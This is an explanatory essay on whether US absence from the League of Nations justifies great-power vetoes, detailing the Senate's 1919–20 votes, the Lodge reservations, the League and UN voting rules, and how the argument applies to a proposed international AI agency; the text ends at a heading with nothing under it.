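# United States Absence from the League of Nations as the Argument for Great-Power Vetoes, and Its Bearing on an International AI Agency

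## The League, the United Nations veto and the argument that links them

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations, an intergovernmental organization, to prevent another war. It existed from January 1920 to April 1946. US President Woodrow Wilson did more than anyone else to create it, but the United States never joined because the Senate would not approve its founding treaty. During the Second World War, American officials planned a successor, the United Nations (UN). Its Security Council, the body responsible for peace and security, has five permanent members, any one of which can block most decisions by voting no.

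A familiar argument, here called the League argument, holds that the League failed because the United States did not join, so a new body must offer the great powers (the handful of states with the most military and economic power) a veto to secure their membership. The argument grew out of the planning for the United Nations, founded in 1945, but it can be made about any proposed body that a powerful state might refuse to join, including an international agency for artificial intelligence, where that state might be the United States or China.

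### The League and collective security

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant of the League of Nations, consists of 26 articles that open the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace with Germany, as well as the peace treaties with Austria, Bulgaria and Hungary. According to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, signing a peace treaty was separate from joining the League. China refused to sign the German treaty because of its terms on the Chinese province of Shantung, but joined the League through the Austrian treaty. Germany took on obligations under the Covenant in 1920 but became a member only in 1926.

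The League's political work was divided between the Assembly, where every member had one vote, and the much smaller Council. The Covenant gave permanent Council seats to the "Principal Allied and Associated Powers", meaning the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, and had the Assembly choose four other members. The United States never took its seat. Germany took a permanent seat in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934, and the number of elected seats grew from four to eleven by 1936.

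The League's Assembly and Council could each take up any matter affecting the peace of the world. The Assembly admitted new members, while the Council drew up disarmament plans and was the first to hear most disputes between states. Most decisions in either body required the agreement of every member present and voting, which gave each of them a veto. Questions of procedure needed only a majority. Under the Covenant, the president of the United States was to summon the first meeting of each body.

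The League tried to keep the peace through collective security, an arrangement in which members agree to respond jointly to an attack on any one of them. Unlike an ordinary alliance, which is directed at an outside rival, collective security commits members in advance to act against any attacker, which may well be a fellow member.

The Covenant did this in stages. Members with a serious dispute promised to take it to arbitration, to a court or to the Council, and not to go to war until three months after the ruling or report. If every Council member other than the parties to the dispute agreed on a report, no League member could go to war with a party that complied with it. If the Council split, League members kept the right to act as they thought necessary. Article 16 treated a member that went to war in breach of these promises as having committed an act of war against all the others, who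 undertook to cut off trade, finance and personal dealings with it at once. The Council could only recommend what military force each government should contribute.

The League used these procedures after Italy invaded Ethiopia. On 7 October 1935 members of the Council found that Italy had violated the Covenant, and economic sanctions followed. Italy occupied Ethiopia anyway, and the sanctions ended on 15 July 1936.

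Article 10 was shorter and broader. Members pledged to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" each other's territory and political independence, with the Council to "advise upon the means". Preserving a border, unlike respecting it, might require a member to send an army, and American opponents of the League concentrated on that possibility.

### How a treaty comes to bind the United States

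An American signature does not commit the United States to a treaty. Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in person on 28 June 1919, but it never bound the United States. The Constitution lets the president make treaties only with the Senate's advice and consent, which requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Arthur Rynearson explains in an interview on the Senate's website that after the Senate consents, the president ratifies the treaty or decides not to. The common statement that the Senate ratifies treaties is therefore slightly wrong.

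The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes how a treaty moves through the Senate. After the president submits it, the treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can recommend it, recommend against it, send it on without a recommendation or not act, in which case the treaty can stay in committee from one Congress to the next. If the treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a resolution of ratification, to which they can add reservations. A reservation is a condition a state attaches to its acceptance of a treaty to limit what the treaty binds it to.

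Reservations and final consent have different thresholds, and the gap between them matters. A simple majority can attach a reservation, while the final vote needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting. With all 100 senators voting, 51 can load a treaty with a condition that its friends dislike, and 34 can then defeat the result. (The Senate of 1919 had 96 members, so 33 were enough.)

Other governments may also have to accept the condition. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican majority leader and Wilson's chief opponent, proposed a resolution that would have blocked American ratification until at least three of the four other principal powers had accepted the reservations in an exchange of notes (Lodge 1919, *The Senate and the League of Nations*). The Senate rejected the treaty both with and without Lodge's reservations.

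The United Nations Charter went through the same constitutional process in 1945 and passed much more easily. Senators had already endorsed a postwar organization "almost unanimously" in the Connally Resolution of 5 November 1943, according to the American Historical Association's wartime pamphlet *Can We Prevent Future Wars?* (1944). President Harry Truman brought the finished Charter to the Senate chamber on 2 July. The Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2 on 28 July, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the United Nations* records.

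### How five states can block the Security Council

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia (in the Soviet Union's former seat), the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten (originally six) for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council can bind states that have no seat on it.

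Under Article 27, procedural decisions require any nine votes, and all others require nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, those words seem to require all five permanent members to vote yes. In practice, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains, only a permanent member's negative vote blocks a resolution, and a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but doesn't want to stop it can abstain.

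Suppose fourteen members of the Council vote for a draft resolution imposing sanctions and one votes against. The resolution fails if the vote against is France's, but passes if it is an elected member's. It also passes if ten members vote for it and five abstain, even if two of those five are permanent members. Elected members can stop a resolution only by acting together. If seven of them withhold their votes, it can get at most eight, one short of the nine it needs.

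The Charter requires any party to a dispute, including a permanent member, to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Parties do not have to abstain from votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions or military action against itself.

A great-power veto is the right, held only by a few named states, to block a decision alone. The League's unanimity rule let any member present block a decision, whereas the UN Charter gives that power only to the five permanent members of the Security Council.

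### The League argument in five premises

Written out in full, with its conclusion as the last step, the argument runs like this:

1. The League failed.
2. It failed largely because the United States was absent.
3. The United States stayed out because it feared that the League could bind it without its consent.
4. A veto removes that fear.
5. So a body that cannot work without certain powers must give them a veto.

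Few people state all five lines of the argument together, but each has well-known defenders. Truman told the senators that the Charter drew its lessons from a world in which one generation had "failed twice to keep the peace" (Truman Library, 1945). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists the absence of the United States first among four causes of the League's failure, ahead of the unanimity rule, the weak tools for punishing aggressors and the members' reluctance to sacrifice their own interests. The Council's *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* reports that historians of American foreign relations ranked the Senate's refusal fifth among the country's worst foreign policy decisions. The same historians ranked the creation of the UN second among its best.

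The fear in the third line was mainly about troops. Lodge asked Americans whether they were willing to put their soldiers and sailors "at the disposition of other nations". The separate peace treaty that the United States made with Germany in 1921 said that no action by the League, its Council or its Assembly would bind the United States unless it expressly consented.

Almost the same words appeared a generation later in the case for the veto. A U.S. State Department paper for the Yalta conference of February 1945 recommended that the permanent members must all agree before the Security Council could act. One advantage it listed was that the United States could prevent any use of its armed forces "without its specific consent". Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the voting rule at the conference.

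The jurist Richard Goldstone has written that there is "no question" that China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States would have stayed out of the UN without permanent seats and a veto. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) questions this view and quotes Goldstone as an example of how writers commonly present the matter.

The first four lines concern one country and its fears about one organization, while the last line draws a conclusion about any body and any power. That conclusion applies only to a power the body "cannot work without". If an organization can do its job without a particular state, the argument gives no reason to offer that state a veto.

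### The same argument about AI

An AI agency here means a proposed intergovernmental body that would set standards for the most capable AI systems, check compliance with them, or both. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Compute means the specialized chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models.

No such agency has both the United States and China as members, but governments have begun to ask for something like it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September with the names of 22 leaders, none of them American or Chinese. It asks UN member states to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

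With the United States and China in the place of the great powers, the argument becomes:

1. An AI agency would fail if frontier AI developed outside its control.
2. It would fail in this way largely because the United States or China was absent, since companies in those two countries build the leading models and have access to much of the compute.
3. Either country would stay out if it feared that the agency could bind it without its consent.
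4. A veto would remove that fear.
5. So an AI agency, which cannot work without the United States and China, must give each of them a veto.

The argument from the League rests on past events, while the argument about an AI agency rests on forecasts, because no one has yet founded such an agency and seen it fail. The feared consequences also differ, since Lodge worried about American soldiers fighting in other countries' wars, whereas an AI agency might order a company to delay a model, open a data centre to inspectors or hand over test results. A veto could cover all of these decisions or only some.

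The United States and China took opposing positions at a Security Council meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". China had by then sponsored its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose founding agreement AsiaOne reported in *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The UN also has two newer forums, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) describes their tasks as assessing evidence and building agreement among countries.

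### Timeline, 1919–2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 1919 | The Allied powers and Germany sign the Treaty of Versailles, which contains the Covenant. | Council on Foreign Relations |
| November 1919 and March 1920 | The US Senate votes the treaty down. | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 10 January 1920 | The Covenant enters into force, without the United States. | U.S. State Department |
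| February–October 1933 | The Assembly finds against Japan over Manchuria. Japan gives notice of withdrawal in March, and Germany does so in October. | U.S. State Department |
| October 1935 – July 1936 | League members impose sanctions on Italy over Ethiopia, then lift them. | U.S. State Department |
| October–November 1943 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China declare in Moscow that they will form a new organization. The Senate passes the Connally Resolution. | American Historical Association |
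| February 1945 | Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agree at Yalta on a veto for the permanent members. | Council on Foreign Relations |
| June–October 1945 | Fifty nations sign the UN Charter on 26 June. The Senate approves it on 28 July, and it enters into force on 24 October. | Truman Library |
| 18 April 1946 | The Assembly votes to dissolve the League. | U.S. State Department |
| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly establishes the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. | Stokel-Walker |
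| 16 July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai. | AsiaOne |
| 21 September 2026 | Leaders including those of Finland, Norway, Germany and Canada call on UN members to explore an international AI institution. | President of the Republic of Finland |

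## How the US Senate rejected the Covenant, 1919–1920

The Senate voted on whether to approve the Treaty of Versailles three times on 19 November 1919 and once more on 19 March 1920. The treaty never got the two-thirds majority it needed, though it came within seven votes in March. Of the 35 senators who voted no that day, 23 were Democrats voting as President Wilson, a fellow Democrat, had asked.

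### The Republican Senate and its factions

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1918, days before the armistice, which made Lodge both majority leader and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. They held the Senate by only 49 seats to 47. With all 96 senators voting, a treaty needed 64 votes, so Wilson needed at least 17 Republicans even if every Democrat supported him.

Wilson had early warning that winning Senate approval would be hard. During Wilson's visit home in February 1919, Lodge got 39 senators to sign a statement raising doubts about the negotiations in Paris, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That was six more than were needed to defeat a treaty.

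Most Democrats, led by Gilbert Hitchcock of Nebraska, wanted the treaty as Wilson had signed it. Most Republicans were reservationists, who would accept the Covenant with conditions. Some of them, the "mild reservationists", wanted so few conditions that Democrats hoped to win them over. The irreconcilables, led by William Borah of Idaho, would not accept the League on any terms.

The Council on Foreign Relations counts a dozen irreconcilables. The last roll call, printed in the Congressional Record (1920), suggests there were slightly more, since 15 Republicans voted or declared themselves against the treaty even with reservations. James Reed of Missouri, a Democrat, was just as opposed. The other Republicans, about 34, were willing to join the League on conditions. The irreconcilables alone had only about half the votes needed to block the treaty.

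### From Lodge's committee to the Senate floor

Wilson delivered the treaty to the Senate in person on 10 July 1919. When asked what he would do if senators tried to change it, he answered, "I shall consent to nothing. The Senate must take its medicine."

Lodge's committee held public hearings from 31 July to 12 September. On 19 August, Wilson answered questions about the League from Lodge and fifteen other committee members at the White House. Lodge later recalled that Wilson took some sharp questioning "in good part" but seemed very tired by the end. Wilson had suffered a minor stroke a month earlier.

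In September Wilson took his case to the public, travelling more than 8,000 miles in three weeks and giving forty speeches. Lodge brought the treaty to the Senate floor on 16 September, while Wilson was still on tour, and from then on Wilson dealt with the senators largely by letter. He fell ill after speaking in Pueblo, Colorado, on 25 September and had a major stroke about a week later. He hid its effects from Congress and the public.

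The committee first tried to amend the treaty. Unlike a reservation, an amendment changes the text for every signatory. One amendment would have given the United States as many votes in the League as the whole British Empire. It lost 38–40, according to *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 54* in Voteview's database of congressional roll calls. After defeats like this one, Lodge pursued the same aims through reservations.

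### What the Lodge reservations said

There were fourteen reservations in November and fifteen in March. The most important was the second, on Article 10. Under the text that Lodge put to the Senate in November, the United States took on no obligation to preserve any other country's territory or independence, or to use its army or navy under any article of the treaty, unless Congress agreed to do so "in any particular case" by an act or joint resolution.

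The reservation left in place the other half of Article 10, the promise to respect members' borders. The United States would have promised not to attack fellow members but would not have promised to defend them. By March the Senate had widened the reservation to cover American "resources" and "any form of economic discrimination", so that Congress would also decide on trade sanctions.

Senators attacked this reservation from both sides. Joseph Robinson, an Arkansas Democrat, said it nullified the most vital provision of the League. Borah thought it protected nothing, because Article 11 made any war or threat of war the League's business and no reservation dealt with that article. He argued that once an American delegate in Geneva had joined a decision to send troops, Congress would keep only "the bare technical right to refuse" and would not dare to use it.

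The first reservation concerned withdrawal from the League. Article 1 of the Covenant let a member withdraw on two years' notice if it had fulfilled its international obligations, but did not say who would judge whether it had. The reservation made the United States the sole judge of whether it had fulfilled its own. It also let Congress give notice by a concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. Robinson objected that this cut the president out of the decision.

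The fourteenth reservation concerned the British Empire, which had six votes in the Assembly to America's one because Britain, four of its dominions and India each had a seat. Under the November text, the United States would not be bound by any decision in which a member and its dominions had together cast more than one vote, or by a decision on its own dispute with a member if any part of that member's empire had voted. The March text kept the rule on disputes but limited the general rule. That rule would not apply where Congress had consented beforehand, and it would end once the Covenant gave the United States as many votes as a member and its dominions combined.

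Other reservations kept certain subjects away from the League. The United States alone would decide which questions were domestic, including immigration and the tariff. It alone would interpret the Monroe Doctrine, its policy that European powers should stay out of the Americas. The sixth reservation withheld American assent to the articles that transferred Germany's rights in Shantung to Japan. The fifteenth, which the Senate added in March, supported self-government for Ireland.

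Many of the reservations gave decisions to Congress, which would have to approve American acceptance of any League mandate (the administration of a former enemy territory), most payments to the League and the appointment of American delegates. Wilson held that the League's unanimity rule already protected the United States, but a president's delegate would cast the American vote, and the senators who backed these reservations wanted Congress to decide.

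The Senate voted on each proposal separately:

| Date | Proposal | For–against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1919 | Amendment: as many League votes for the United States as for the British Empire | 38–40 | Voteview |
| 29 October 1919 | Amendment: no Assembly vote for members in dispute with each other | 36–47 | Voteview |
| 7 November 1919 | Borah's proposal: all four principal allies must act on the reservations | 25–63 | Voteview |
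| 7 November 1919 | Three of the four principal allies must accept the reservations | 48–40 | Voteview |
| 8 November 1919 | Reservation on withdrawal | 50–35 | Voteview |
| 18 November 1919 | Reservation 15: the United States decides which questions affect its honour and interest | 36–56 | Voteview |
| 18 November 1919 | American Council member may not agree to any use of US forces before Congress does | 34–50 | Voteview |
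| 9 March 1920 | Reservation on the British Empire's votes | 57–20 | Voteview |
| 15 March 1920 | Reservation on Article 10 | 56–26 | Voteview |
| 18 March 1920 | Reed's reservation on questions of honour or vital interest | 27–48 | Voteview |

The failed reservation 15 of November (a different text from the later one on Ireland) would have gone much further than the others. It would have let the United States alone decide which questions affected its honour and interest, and keep those questions from arbitration and from the League Council. A government can claim that almost any dispute affects its honour and interest, so the reservation amounted to a general right to opt out. At least nine of the 56 votes against it came from Republicans, since there were only 47 Democrats. Reed tried again in March with "vital interest" in place of "interest" and did worse. A majority therefore wanted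 protection on particular subjects but not a general right to opt out.

### The condition that the allies accept

Robinson also attacked the condition in Lodge's November resolution that three of the four principal allies (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) accept the reservations. He said its only possible purpose was to make ratification difficult. He was sure Japan would refuse because of Shantung, and thought Britain and France would probably refuse too.

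Japan's refusal alone would not have mattered, because the condition allowed one refusal. Britain and France both indicated that they would accept the reservations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Only one more acceptance, from Italy or Japan, would then have been needed.

On 19 March 1920, just before the last vote, Lodge had the Senate replace this condition. The new one required no exchange of notes and treated a government's silence, up to the time the United States deposited its ratification, as acceptance. But it applied to every signatory, 32 by Lodge's count, and not only to the four principal allies. Lodge told the Senate that if any of them objected, "the United States stays out" until the objector accepted. Any one signatory could therefore keep the United States out by objecting, which Japan could not have done on its own under the November text.

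### The votes of 19 November 1919

On 15 November the Senate voted to end its debate by invoking cloture for the first time in its history. Three days later Wilson wrote to Hitchcock, who had told him that the Democrats would welcome his advice before the final vote. Wilson said the Lodge resolution provided for the "nullification of the treaty" and hoped the treaty's friends would vote against it. He thought the door would "probably" then be open for a genuine resolution of ratification. Lodge read the letter aloud in the Senate and said that comment was superfluous.

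The Senate voted first on the version with reservations, which lost 39–55. With 94 senators voting, it needed 63 votes and fell 24 short. Wilson's supporters and the irreconcilables voted together against it.

The Senate then voted 63 to 30 to reconsider, which required only a simple majority. Democrats spent several hours trying to win over mild reservationists. When the Lodge resolution came up again, it got 41 votes, two more than before but still about 20 short of the required two-thirds.

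Oscar Underwood, an Alabama Democrat, then moved to approve the treaty without conditions. The motion failed 38–53, 23 votes short of the 61 it needed. This time the reservationists joined the irreconcilables in voting no, and McCumber of North Dakota was the only Republican to vote yes.

Some reference works get these votes wrong. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center dates the unconditional vote to the day after the Lodge vote, but Voteview dates both to 19 November. The Visitor Center also gives the March result as 35–49, which implies that most senators voted no. Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty*, from a textbook, describes the March vote as one on the treaty without reservations that fell six votes short. For that vote, the Congressional Record prints the resolution with all fifteen reservations and lists 49 senators in favour and 35 against.

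### The last attempt, and who could have made two-thirds

Senators from both sides met for about two weeks in January 1920 to look for a compromise but agreed only on minor reservations. The Senate took the treaty up again in February. Wilson wrote to Hitchcock on 8 March that he still opposed any reservation that did more than interpret the text.

Many Democrats now ignored Wilson. The final vote was 49–35 in favor of the treaty with reservations, seven short of the 56 needed for a two-thirds majority. The Evening Post's *Dead Without Hope of Revival* (1920) reported that 21 Democrats and 28 Republicans voted for it, and 23 Democrats and 12 Republicans voted against. Fourteen more Democrats supported it than in November.

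The twelve senators who did not vote would not have changed the result. Eight supported the resolution and four opposed it, and all were paired, meaning that senators on opposite sides had agreed not to vote. Because approval required a two-thirds majority, each opponent was paired with two supporters. Four of the supporters were in the chamber and announced that they would have voted yes if they had been free to. With all twelve votes included, the count would have been 57–39, again seven short of the number needed, which was 64 in a full Senate.

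Neither party could have approved the treaty alone. The version Wilson wanted needed 17 Republicans as well as every Democrat, and he had found only one. The version with reservations was much closer to passing. Twenty-four Democrats, counting one absentee, opposed it in March. If seven of them had changed sides, it would have passed even with every irreconcilable voting no. It would also have passed if eleven of the 35 senators who voted against it had stayed away.

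Even in November, two-thirds of the Senate may have supported joining in some form, though not on the same terms. Thirty-nine senators voted for the treaty with reservations at the first attempt, and 38 voted for it without them. If no more than 14 senators were in both groups, at least 63 voted for one version or the other that day.

### Wilson, Lodge or Article 10

The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the treaty would probably have passed if Wilson had been willing to compromise. The March vote supports this, since the treaty fell only seven votes short and Wilson had asked the senators who could have made up the difference to vote no. Even if they had defied him, he might still have blocked the treaty, because the final step, ratification, was up to him. During the March debate, Hitchcock called it "improbable" that the treaty would reach Wilson, and just as improbable that he would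 accept it.

Pride aside, Wilson refused the reservations because he thought they would handicap the League and that Article 10 was the heart of the Covenant. Some Democrats plainly agreed. Robinson argued at length in his speech that the United States would be abandoning the new states it had helped to create, and the speech is hard to read as mere obedience to the president.

Rusty Eder argues in Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?* that Lodge wrote conditions he knew Wilson would reject, and infers that Lodge had no intention of seeing the treaty approved. Lodge hated Wilson and said so. After the March vote, Hitchcock asked the Senate to wait a day or two before sending the treaty back to the White House, but Lodge refused.

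Lodge may have wanted the treaty to pass. He had earlier supported Theodore Roosevelt's call for a league to keep the peace, and he voted for the treaty with his reservations. But a senator who wanted the treaty to fail and Wilson to take the blame would have cast the same votes. Any plan to defeat the treaty this way also depended on Wilson opposing the reservations. If Wilson had told Democrats to accept them, Lodge would have had to get the treaty through or openly oppose his own reservations.

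The objections to Article 10 were real. The reservation on it passed by 56–26 in March, and since there were only 49 Republicans, at least seven Democrats must have voted for it. (Some of the 56 were probably irreconcilables, who, as Robinson complained, could vote to add conditions to the treaty and then vote against the whole thing.) These objections explain why the treaty could not pass as Wilson signed it. But the reservations answered them for everyone except the irreconcilables, so Wilson's refusal to accept the reservations best explains why the treaty also failed with them attached.

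This complicates the third line of the League argument, which concerns American fear of being bound without consent. That fear did lead the Senate to reject the unconditional treaty. But by March 1920 a clear majority of senators would have joined on terms that dealt with it, and most of the votes against those terms came from Democrats, whose president thought they gave the United States too much freedom. No voting rule or reservation would have satisfied Borah, because he objected to taking part in Europe's affairs at all. He asked his Republican colleagues which of their reservations protected the country against "entangling alliances".

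### Why the League could open without the United States

The Treaty of Versailles did not need American ratification to take effect. Most treaties have an entry-into-force clause, which specifies which or how many states must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. Article 440 required ratification by Germany and any three of the five Principal Allied and Associated Powers, so none of the five could hold up the treaty alone. Once in force, it would bind the states that had ratified it, and others could join later.

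Germany and enough of the Allies deposited their ratifications in Paris on 10 January 1920. The *Treaty of Versailles* entered into force at 4:15 that afternoon, according to the heading in the American treaty series, which adds that "the United States was not a party". The United States made its own peace with Germany in 1921. In the preamble to that treaty, printed in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set's *Treaty of Peace with Germany*, it acknowledged that the Treaty of Versailles had come into force under Article 440 without it.

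The League began on the day the treaty took effect, so it was already ten weeks old when the Senate voted for the last time. Article 440 did not require all five powers to ratify, so the senators who voted no in November could only keep their own country out. If it had required all five, they would have held up the League and the peace with Germany for everyone.

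## The League's unanimity rule and the veto the United States would have had

If the Senate had approved the treaty, the United States would have taken a permanent seat on the League Council. Almost all Council decisions required every member's agreement, so the United States could have blocked them by voting no. Wilson told the Foreign Relations Committee this in August 1919, but the Senate still rejected the treaty.

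The fourth line of the League argument holds that a veto removes a great power's fear of being bound without its consent. The Senate's rejection of the League is awkward for this argument, because the United States would have had a veto there. The Senate rejected the League partly because of what members promised before the League voted on anything.

### What needed unanimity and what did not

Under Article 5, a decision of the Council or the Assembly normally needed "the agreement of all the Members of the League represented at the meeting". A member could block a decision by attending and voting no, but not by staying away or abstaining. When the Council expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December 1939 for attacking Finland, three members abstained and two were absent, but the notes in the U.S. State Department edition of the Covenant describe the vote as unanimous.

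The Covenant set different rules for several kinds of decision:

| Decision | Whose agreement it needed | Could the United States alone have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on how to meet an attack on a member (Article 10) | Every Council member voting | Yes |
| Procedure, including committees of investigation (Article 5) | A majority of the members represented | No |
| Admission of a new League member (Article 1) | Two-thirds of the Assembly | No |
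| A new permanent seat on the Council (Article 4) | The whole Council and a majority of the Assembly | Yes |
| A Council report that restrains members from war (Article 15) | Every Council member except the parties to the dispute | Yes, unless it was a party |
| An Assembly report with the same effect (Article 15) | Every Council member and a majority of the other members, except the parties | Yes, unless it was a party |
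| Expulsion of a member that broke the Covenant (Article 16) | Every other Council member | Yes, unless it was the member facing expulsion |
| Amendment of the Covenant (Article 26) | Ratification by every Council member and a majority of the Assembly's members | Yes |

The voting rule for disputes was the most complicated. The Council could publish a report on a dispute by a simple majority, but the report constrained states only if every Council member outside the dispute supported it. Either party could move the dispute to the Assembly by asking within 14 days. Many more states voted there, but each Council member outside the dispute still had a veto.

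A member that rejected an amendment was not bound by it but had to leave the League. The United States would never have faced that choice, because no amendment could take effect until every Council member had ratified it.

League members without a seat on the Council could also have a veto. Article 4 required the Council to invite any such member to "sit as a member", with a vote, when it discussed something that specially affected that member. A small state could therefore block a Council decision about itself, at least under the articles that did not exclude the votes of the parties to a dispute.

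### A vote under Article 10

Suppose the United States has joined the League, and in 1920 one member invades another. Neither the invader nor the victim is on the Council, which has nine members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Belgium, Brazil, Spain and Greece. The Council invites both to join the discussion, which makes eleven votes. A delegate proposes that the Council advise every League member to send troops.

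Any of the nine can stop the proposal. On the wording of the Covenant, so can the invader, since the rule that leaves out the parties' votes appears in Article 15 and not in Article 10. (Wilson seems to have read Article 10 differently. He told the senators that the American vote would be needed unless the United States was itself a party.)

A unanimous Council vote was advice that each government could accept or reject. In the United States, the president would have made a recommendation to Congress, and Congress would have decided whether to go to war.

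An American vote against would have stopped the Council from advising members on how to meet their obligation under Article 10. The United States would still have been bound by that article to preserve the territory of any member that was attacked from outside.

### Wilson's meeting with the Foreign Relations Committee

Wilson opened the meeting of 19 August 1919 by reading a statement, which the U.S. Congressional Serial Set prints with the questions that followed. He said that the Council could give no advice under Article 10 without the American vote, that every government was free to reject the advice, and that Congress would keep its power over war and peace. He described the pledge in Article 10 as a moral obligation, "binding in conscience only, not in law". He also called the article the backbone of the Covenant, without which the League would be "hardly more than an influential debating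 society".

Borah asked whether a legal obligation would arise if nobody disputed that an invasion had occurred. Wilson said the United States would be legally obliged to apply the Covenant's automatic punishments, but not to go to war. Philander Knox, a Pennsylvania Republican and former secretary of state, asked about an invasion that only force could repel. Wilson said the United States would then be under "an absolutely compelling moral obligation", but not a legal one.

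Warren Harding, who would succeed Wilson as president, asked what use Articles 10 and 11 were if any country could decide that its obligation was only moral. Wilson replied that a legal obligation "specifically binds you to do a particular thing under certain sanctions", while a moral obligation leaves the country to judge whether the circumstances call for action. He thought moral obligations were superior to legal ones, and said they had "greater binding force".

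The senators had trouble following this. Porter McCumber, later the only Republican to vote for the treaty without conditions, said he thought Articles 10 and 11 created legal obligations that Americans were bound in conscience to carry out. Wilson answered that the word "legal" hardly applied in international law, where it did not mean the same thing as in national law.

Harding had already asked Wilson whether the United States would break its obligations by staying out if forces from the Balkans attacked Italy's new territory and the Council called for troops. Wilson said Americans would judge that for themselves. Hitchcock pointed out that the Council could act only unanimously, so the American representative would already have agreed to the call for troops.

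Hitchcock meant this as reassurance, but Borah saw a danger in it. If the American representative voted yes, Borah said, the power to decide on war would pass from Congress to "one individual who sits on the council". John Sharp Williams, a Mississippi Democrat who supported Wilson, denied this and said Congress would still have to act. But he added that Congress would be doing "a dishonorable thing" if it refused after the Council had acted properly. Borah said this brought them back to one person binding Congress.

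Wilson thought Congress had enough protection. The American representative would vote as Washington instructed, and he found it inconceivable that those instructions would favour a war that Americans opposed. Congress could then judge whether the instructions had been well founded. Albert Fall of New Mexico asked whether it would be disastrous for the League if Congress rejected what the representative had agreed to. "It might", Wilson said, but he thought Congress would have to take that responsibility if its judgment differed from the world's.

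Frank Brandegee, a Connecticut Republican, raised the opposite objection. He said the League looked "like a rope of sand" if every country's legislature could refuse to do what the Council advised. Wilson expected refusals to be rare. He believed that Germany would not have dared to start the war if it had known how many countries would combine against it, and that a promise made in advance would deter the next aggressor.

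The objections of Borah and Brandegee are in tension, but together they identify a real difficulty. If aggressors believe a pledge, it will deter them, but their belief also makes it harder for Congress to refuse when the time comes. Wilson needed the pledge to be firm enough to frighten an aggressor and loose enough to leave Congress free, and he relied on the word "moral" to do both. His position wasn't incoherent, since governments often keep promises that no court can enforce. But the more seriously Americans took the promise, the less their legal freedom to break it could reassure them.

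McCumber suggested a reservation declaring that Congress could use its own judgment and that refusing the Council's advice would not breach the treaty. Wilson replied, "We differ, Senator, only as to the form of action." He was willing to interpret the pledge in a separate statement but not in the resolution of ratification, because he believed that other governments, including Germany's, would then have to accept the American wording. The reservation the Senate later adopted went further by dropping the standing pledge to defend other members.

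### Obligations that a veto would not have stopped

Article 16, like Article 10, committed members before any vote. Its trade boycott needed no Council decision to take effect, so an American veto on the Council could not have prevented it. McCumber asked Wilson whether the United States would be as free to choose about a boycott as about force. Wilson said that breaches of certain articles brought on an automatic boycott, and "in that we would have no choice".

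The United States would also have lost its vote on a report about any dispute of its own. Brandegee gave the example of a dispute with Britain, taken up by the Assembly, over an American ship's right to enter an English port. Wilson said that Canada, Australia and the other parts of the British Empire with Assembly seats could not vote on the report either, because for diplomatic purposes there was only one British Empire. Brandegee replied that the Covenant did not say so, and that David Hunter Miller, the American delegation's legal adviser, had given the committee three different answers on this point.

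An adverse report would not have required the United States to do anything. But if the report was unanimous apart from the parties and Britain complied with it, the United States could not have gone to war over the ship without breaking the Covenant and triggering the boycott in Article 16.

Even the exception for domestic affairs depended on other countries. Article 15 barred the Council from making a recommendation on a matter that international law left solely to one of the parties, but the Council decided which matters qualified. Wilson told the committee that immigration, tariffs and naturalization were "incontestably domestic questions". Senators could agree with him and still want the United States to decide alone which questions were domestic, if they doubted that the other Council members would always agree.

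Other members' vetoes could also have kept the United States bound by an obligation it had come to regret. If it had joined and later wanted Article 10 removed from the Covenant, any other Council member could have blocked the amendment by refusing to ratify it. The United States could have used its own veto to stop new action, but not to end a commitment it had already made.

Leaving the League itself was simpler. Wilson told Borah that the United States alone would decide whether it had met its obligations before withdrawing, and that "the public opinion of the world" would be the only restraint.

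This weakens the fourth line of the League argument but does not refute it. A veto over the Council's decisions did not remove the senators' fear, because some American obligations did not depend on those decisions and because the president's representative would cast the vote. A defender could reply that the Senate was rejecting those obligations rather than the veto, and that a veto would be enough in an organization whose members owed nothing until it made a decision. That reply is reasonable, but it concerns what members promise as well as how they vote.

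Sharing the veto with every other League member would not have made it less useful to the United States. A senator worried about being drawn into a war had no reason to mind that Belgium could also block a decision. The UN Charter later limited the veto to five states, which made it easier for the Security Council to act but gave the United States no extra protection against being outvoted. The Charter did protect it more in one respect, because a permanent member can veto enforcement measures in its own dispute.

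### How Japan blocked the Council over Manchuria

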